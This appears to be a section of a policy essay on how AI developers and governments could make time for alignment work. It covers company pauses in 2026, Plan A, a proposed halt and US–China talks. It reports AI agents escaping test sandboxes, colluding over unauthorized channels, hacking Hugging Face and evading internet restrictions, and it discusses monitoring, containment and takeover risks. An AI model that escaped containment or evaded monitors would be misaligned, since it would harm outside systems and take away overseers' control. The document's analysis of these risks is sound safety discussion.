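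The promise would have given a careful leader more time by taking OpenAI out of the race. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would have had to judge for itself whether another project was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. There is no public case of OpenAI applying the clause. According to Euronews (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody controlled it alone. That aim fits poorly with helping one project finish first.

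OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power was easier to check. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20%. They said that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, although the team's total use never came close to the promised share. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team received 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

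OpenAI had not made clear how it would count the 20% it had pledged. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz also quotes, didn't know whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Even 5% is more than twice the highest share in the New Yorker's report. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety as a whole, which would let it count work outside the team, though it had announced the pledge and the team together.

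A close rival probably wasn't the main reason for the refusals. When OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, GPT-4 was four months into its long run at the top of Epoch AI's index. If quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of capability research, as one model in an earlier section assumes, giving up a fifth of it would have made a year's progress take about six weeks longer. OpenAI couldn't know how long its run would last, but the refusals are hard to blame on a competitor a few weeks behind. Former staff accused the company of putting product launches ahead of safety, and a company can be under pressure to launch products even without a close rival.

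Anthropic's main promise, made in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, was to pause development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

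Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that less responsible ones would take the lead if it slowed down alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it didn't make sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. An advocate of the change recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones.

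Under the new condition, a company has to pause only if it has a significant lead, which is when pausing would hurt it least. The condition also works badly if several companies adopt it. Suppose two companies are three weeks apart and both are eight months ahead of everyone else. Neither has a significant lead over the other, so neither has to pause, although if both stopped, they could pause for months and still be ahead of the rest.

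### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first stop of 2026 came after its AI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorized channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the level of hacking ability defined as critical in its own rules.

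On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for good results. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI had already restarted part of the work and was running smaller training runs and tests, but that its largest planned run was still on hold. By OpenAI's account, that run resumed on 28 August. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones.

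OpenAI paused at a commercially awkward time. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. The new precautions also require more computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its AI during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work, and this monitoring will continue after the pause.

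The next pause came a month later, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it paused training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI also permanently abandoned the affected training run, although the training had already penalized such escapes.

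That pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used the time to let teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and several routes to the live internet, which engineers then closed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. Eleven days could be useful for security work, which was most of what OpenAI did, because agents can search for flaws quickly and engineers can test each repair. Alignment research that people have to judge would progress much less in the same time.

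OpenAI also held back a finished model. The Wall Street Journal reported that at the end of September the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A company loses sales when it postpones a release, but unlike a halt in training, the delay does not necessarily reduce its lead time.

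In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had escaped from badly configured test environments and reached real systems. In response, it froze some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and paused only non-essential training. 北京商报 reports that it also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

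In its longest pause, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work first. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, so it also had public shareholders to satisfy.

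Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If a company builds a new generation every four months, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could add 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because the company can keep working with its older models while it waits.

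### Calls to slow down together

Each of these stops was a single company's decision, though many employees at these companies had already asked for a way to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not propose starting the slowdown immediately.

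On 11 September 2026, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). The next day, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

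Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Larsen's case for using lead time late. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, and explicitly not halting training. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally with other governments. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluator access.

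*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI was among the supporters. Sam Altman accepted that focusing on safety would have downsides but thought it was worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and cited Meta's own delay.

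In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) noted that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. They listed the main obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the wish for profit and opposition from President Donald Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety. Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a strong, smart president.

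On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. In December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal controls and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these steps limits how fast a company may build more capable AI, but they could make a later slowdown easier to check, because an auditor inside each company can see training that rivals can't.

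In November, Pachocki made a more specific suggestion, that all developers stay below a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. One of his measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its results on a logarithmic version, in which lower is better. On a fixed sample of the company's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thought unknown new abilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he did not propose that range as the limit.

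A common limit would let a leader stop without being overtaken, provided everyone stopped at the same level. Perplexity alone can't guarantee that, because each company uses different data and training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in that stage. Pachocki therefore wanted to combine perplexity with other tests. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported the same approach. They said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

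In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. By early December the companies had announced no common limit on capability or pace. According to Exame, Axios spoke with more than two dozen people and reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside the company or stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model inside would protect the public from some misuse, but it wouldn't slow the company's research or prevent an accident during internal use.

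### How much time the companies gave up

The table shows each stop as a share of three periods: six weeks, which is roughly the lead between American companies that the public record supports; two months, the low end of Greenblatt's Plan C; and the extra year that Amodei gave as his lower figure. The shares are upper limits because they count each stop as if all capability work had ceased.

| Stop | Length | Share of a six-week lead | Share of a two-month lead | Share of an extra year |
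|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 33% | 23% | 4% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 26% | 18% | 3% |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least 42 days | 100% | 69% | 12% |

These sacrifices are substantial relative to a company's own lead. Anthropic's delay could use up its entire lead over its nearest American competitor. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. AI assistance also makes a delay more of a sacrifice. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so stopping completely for six weeks would give up almost as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have without that help. A company will therefore sometimes slow down even when a rival is close.

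The stops were short compared with the time the work needs. Even Anthropic's delay lasted only about half of the three months that Kokotajlo considered too short for solving alignment. The companies also kept much of their research running, so they lost less time than the table suggests.

The companies' reasons for stopping also weaken the evidence. A company whose AI has just attacked outsiders has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of a worse attack. It gets most of the benefit of repairing its own systems. If it spent months on alignment research, much of the benefit would go to the rest of the world while the company bore the whole burden. OpenAI's two pauses in training were mainly self-interested. Anthropic's later delay is better evidence because no incident forced it, although protecting its models and secrets better is also in its commercial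 interest.

Outsiders can't fully check the explanations either, because a pause for safety looks much like a failed run. 刘 reported that after OpenAI's August announcement, some commentators in China suspected it was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's published account of the September incident makes it less likely that the explanation in that case was purely an excuse, but it doesn't show how much progress the company lost.

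Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to follow its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay in front. Companies' promises don't reliably predict these choices. OpenAI failed to deliver computing power it had publicly pledged, while Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause but delayed its next model nine months later.

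None of the stops happened when a company believed that its next model could give it a decisive advantage or take over safety research. The reward for continuing would then be far larger, and a rival a few weeks behind might seem to threaten the company's survival. The danger would also be harder to deny, which could make managers more cautious than they were in 2026. A smaller test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pre-training. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if they aren't. If competitors have caught up by then, each further week would hurt Anthropic's competitive position more than each of the first six.

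## Making time by international agreement

Each company that stopped work in 2026 gave up part of its lead, so it could stop for only weeks. If governments enforced the same limit on every project, no project would fall behind by obeying it, so none would need a lead. The time available would be however long the agreement lasted.

The earlier formula gives the time inside the safe window as W/v + h, where W/v is the time AI takes to cross the window and h is the length of the halt. A company with a careless rival can halt for no longer than its lead, but under an enforced limit the halt can last as long as the limit holds. If AI takes two months to cross the window, a company with a four-month lead has at most six months for alignment research, while a ten-year agreement gives everybody more than ten years. For the research to benefit from AI labour, governments would have to set the limit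 inside the window.

An agreement also makes time without the force a pivotal act would need, because governments consent to it. Nobody first has to build and align a dangerous AI or become strong enough to override everyone else, and fear gives rivals less reason to hurry. But a government can later withdraw its consent, and it may cheat in the meantime.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but the opinions in that essay are his own.

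In the late 2020s, the United States concludes that it can't control AI while racing China, and proposes joint regulation. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments first take control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the US, China or countries that depend on those two. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.

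The two countries then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the countries can trace many of the others through sales records. Alexander says they could find 98.5% of all the chips. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is running. He expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.

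After a temporary shutdown, AI development speeds up again in the early 2030s, within a limit that both countries raise together. Existing companies still train and sell the models, but they have to publish their new algorithms, which gives them less reason to invest in finding more. AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from additional chips, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them.

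In the mid-2030s, the two countries begin a long pause inside the safe window, with AI about as capable as the best human experts. Today's alignment methods might work on such systems, but the plan relies mainly on keeping them contained. The data centres' connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search everyone who leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each model's actions and readable reasoning and report anything suspicious to people.

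The first research task is to make these systems trustworthy enough not to fake their results. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work after that. He says the stage lasts about ten years, although a pause beginning in the mid-2030s leaves only about five before 2040. Around then, if people are sure of the result, they give aligned AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy. In the story, superintelligence follows in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander adds that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be certain, people should wait.

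This would not feel slow to most people. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such growth could start a new race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The agreement therefore confines AI-driven growth to monitored zones, so inspectors have to watch factories as well as data centres, and governments have more to disagree about.

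### What ends the agreement

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect.

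Hidden chips set another deadline. Alexander assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He reports that AI Futures Project estimates this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. His 1.5% is slightly more pessimistic than the plan's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). The supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence, assuming it begins a year before the deal.

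The hidden project would be slow because it would have little computing power. For a rough calculation, suppose that without a deal, the leading company would have had a fifth of the world's AI computing power and would have needed three years to reach superintelligence. A secret project with 1.5% would have about a thirteenth of the company's computing power. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, as in the model of risk ceilings, the secret project would need about 11 years. But if the company would have needed only one year, the secret project would need less than four, and the pause in the mid-2030s might come too late.

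The deal's starting date matters for the same reason. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of AI Futures Project, warns that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has taken over coding, because the hidden systems could already do much of the remaining work. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that point.

Training a dangerous AI also takes less computing power over time. Once a university's computers are enough, inspectors can't find every machine that matters. One reader argued that the plan should therefore restrict who may learn about new algorithms, as governments do with nuclear weapons design. Another replied that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret. The hidden project might also make a breakthrough itself. The reader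 who quoted the supplement noted that the project's chips could do as much computing as more than a million human brains if it found algorithms as efficient as the brain's. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* was that such sudden discoveries seem to be rare among projects with far less computing power than the leaders.

The agreement would make its own collapse more dangerous. Tom Davidson, co-author of the earlier model of a software intelligence explosion, describes the problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world builds up an enormous stock of chips that companies may not use to advance AI at full speed. If the deal breaks down, companies can use those chips in a far faster race than the one the deal prevented. Davidson adds that a defector could immediately use all the published algorithms that regulators had banned as too dangerous,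 and that more companies and countries would be able to race. The American lead of six to nine months would also be gone, because China would have caught up.

How much harm a failed agreement does depends on how dangerous AI would have been without it. If AI was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race after the agreement fails can't add much risk. But if a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual and the risk was 10%, a failed agreement could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

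AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side can destroy the other's chips if the deal ends. This resembles the standoff Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected, except that governments would arrange it in advance. The plan depends on a government being willing to attack in the short time a race would allow, and neither side can destroy chips it can't locate.

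### A halt that does not rely on AI researchers

Researchers at MIRI proposed a stricter agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable AI until it could continue safely, but would let people keep using existing systems. The coalition would cap the computation used in any training run, track chips to enforce the cap, and ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The proposal is open-ended and doesn't depend on AI systems to solve alignment.

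Both agreements require locating chips and inspecting data centres, so much of the technical preparation is the same. But Plan A allows AI to advance to expert level in order to use its labour, while the halt keeps AI well below that level because MIRI doubts that anyone can safely get the hard research from such a system.

An agreement doesn't settle the sceptics' earlier argument about the safe window. If AI becomes dangerous before it can do the hard research, Plan A brings the world to the most dangerous point and holds it there for years. AI Futures Project replied to one doubtful reader that if people couldn't control expert-level AI, governments would have to pause at whatever lower level they could control. If alignment took longer than expected, it said, they could extend the plan. Pausing at a lower level reduces what the AI can contribute, and extending the plan requires a longer-lasting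 treaty.

The supporters of a halt have to say who would solve alignment instead. One of them suggested in the same discussion that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use the halt to make people more intelligent. AI Futures Project answered that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly, and that more intelligent people might build superintelligence sooner. A smaller group of enhanced researchers could be ready earlier, but choosing or editing the genes of embryos would still mean waiting for the children to grow up.

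### How long a halt could last

The longer a halt lasts, the more chances the agreement has to fail. The table assumes a constant yearly chance of collapse. Plan A's slowdown lasts about ten years. AI Futures Project's discussion describes Plan S, a full shutdown, as an attempt to gain more than 25 years, and gives 40 years as the minimum for enhancing the population.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 40 years |
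|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and past treaties aren't enough to work it out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But most of its members had little chance of building a bomb, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the two countries best able to break it. The yearly chance of failure might also fall as inspectors gain experience, or rise as cheaper training makes cheating easier.

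The other evidence is Larsen's war games, in which agreements to hold AI back often broke down. He and his colleagues don't seem to have published how many games they ran, how often the agreements failed or what ended them. A war game covers years of diplomacy in hours, its players face no real consequences if the simulated world ends, and its organizers choose the events that strain the agreement. The games can show ways a treaty might fail, but we can't use them to estimate a yearly failure rate for the table. The result also counts against Plan A, which needs a treaty too, though a shorter one.

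One reader of *AI 2040* proposed making an agreement's collapse less harmful by having the US, China and their allies destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The reader estimated that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to reach another agreement. This would remove most of what Davidson calls dry tinder. AI Futures Project thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more if nobody else had any. The reader answered that the hidden chips would wear out in about five years, and that other countries would notice and bomb any robot factories the secret project built.

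The same reader doubted that officials could slow algorithmic progress. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company's new training method makes its model slightly more capable in a way that standard tests don't show. The American regulator has 200 employees and many unrelated complaints to handle, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The reader expected such a system to slow progress by a factor of two at most. If that is right, a limit on chips or on the size of training runs would be more dependable than a rule that requires officials to judge each discovery.

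### One government or coalition acting alone

A country that can't get a rival's agreement can still make its own companies slow down together, as in Greenblatt's Plan B. But that plan assumes one to three years, and an eight-month lead is too short unless the rival slows too. By the earlier formula, a halt uses up the lead after L/(1 − s) months, where s is the share of the rival's progress that depends on new work by the leader. With an eight-month lead, s has to be at least a third for a one-year halt and about 78% for a three-year halt. If American companies had already prevented all copying and their lead had grown to the 13 months that IFP estimates, they could halt for 13 months even if China's speed didn't change.

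A coalition could gain more time by denying China chips, since its members include most of the countries that make chipmaking equipment. But this would increase the hostility that makes a race dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. He sees the opposite problem in Plan A, where the terms that would persuade China to sign, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept.

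### Objections to any enforced limit

The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) objects that only one side would obey a treaty. It argues that American courts would enforce the treaty at home, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not obey it, and that because China is behind, it gains whenever everyone else slows down. Plan A's inspections are designed for a partner that behaves this way. They don't rely on Chinese courts, and a government that moved a large data centre out of the system would struggle to hide it. The objection is stronger against an agreement that has no inspections or that depends on limiting research in people's heads.

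People who expect slow progress object that if AI won't become dangerous for decades, an agreement would delay medicines and economic growth for nothing. By Davidson's argument, it might even add danger. Alexander concedes that he is wrong about everything if the world is only heading for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. A government could prepare the inspections now and impose the limit only when AI research speeds up sharply, but by then it might be too late to find the hidden chips.

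An agreement also concentrates power. Two governments would control nearly all the world's advanced computing, while other countries would get access to the AI and a share of the wealth but have little say. One reader of Plan A thought that a government convinced of the danger would take over the private companies rather than leave superintelligence to them. The plan is meant to limit this concentration by publishing research, keeping several companies in business and making the same AI available to everybody. Those protections would last only as long as both governments respected them.

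### US–China talks at the end of 2026

The two governments began talking about AI again in 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The previous official dialogue had taken place two years earlier, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

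At their September summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the US to stay ahead. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

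Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xi called for the two countries to guard jointly against safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but did not explain what the guardrails were. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) described promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

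None of the announced measures limits the training of more capable AI, counts chips or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. An incident channel could give both governments earlier evidence of danger, and shared testing methods could help them agree on where to set a cap. But their dispute over chips was getting worse. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the summit, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
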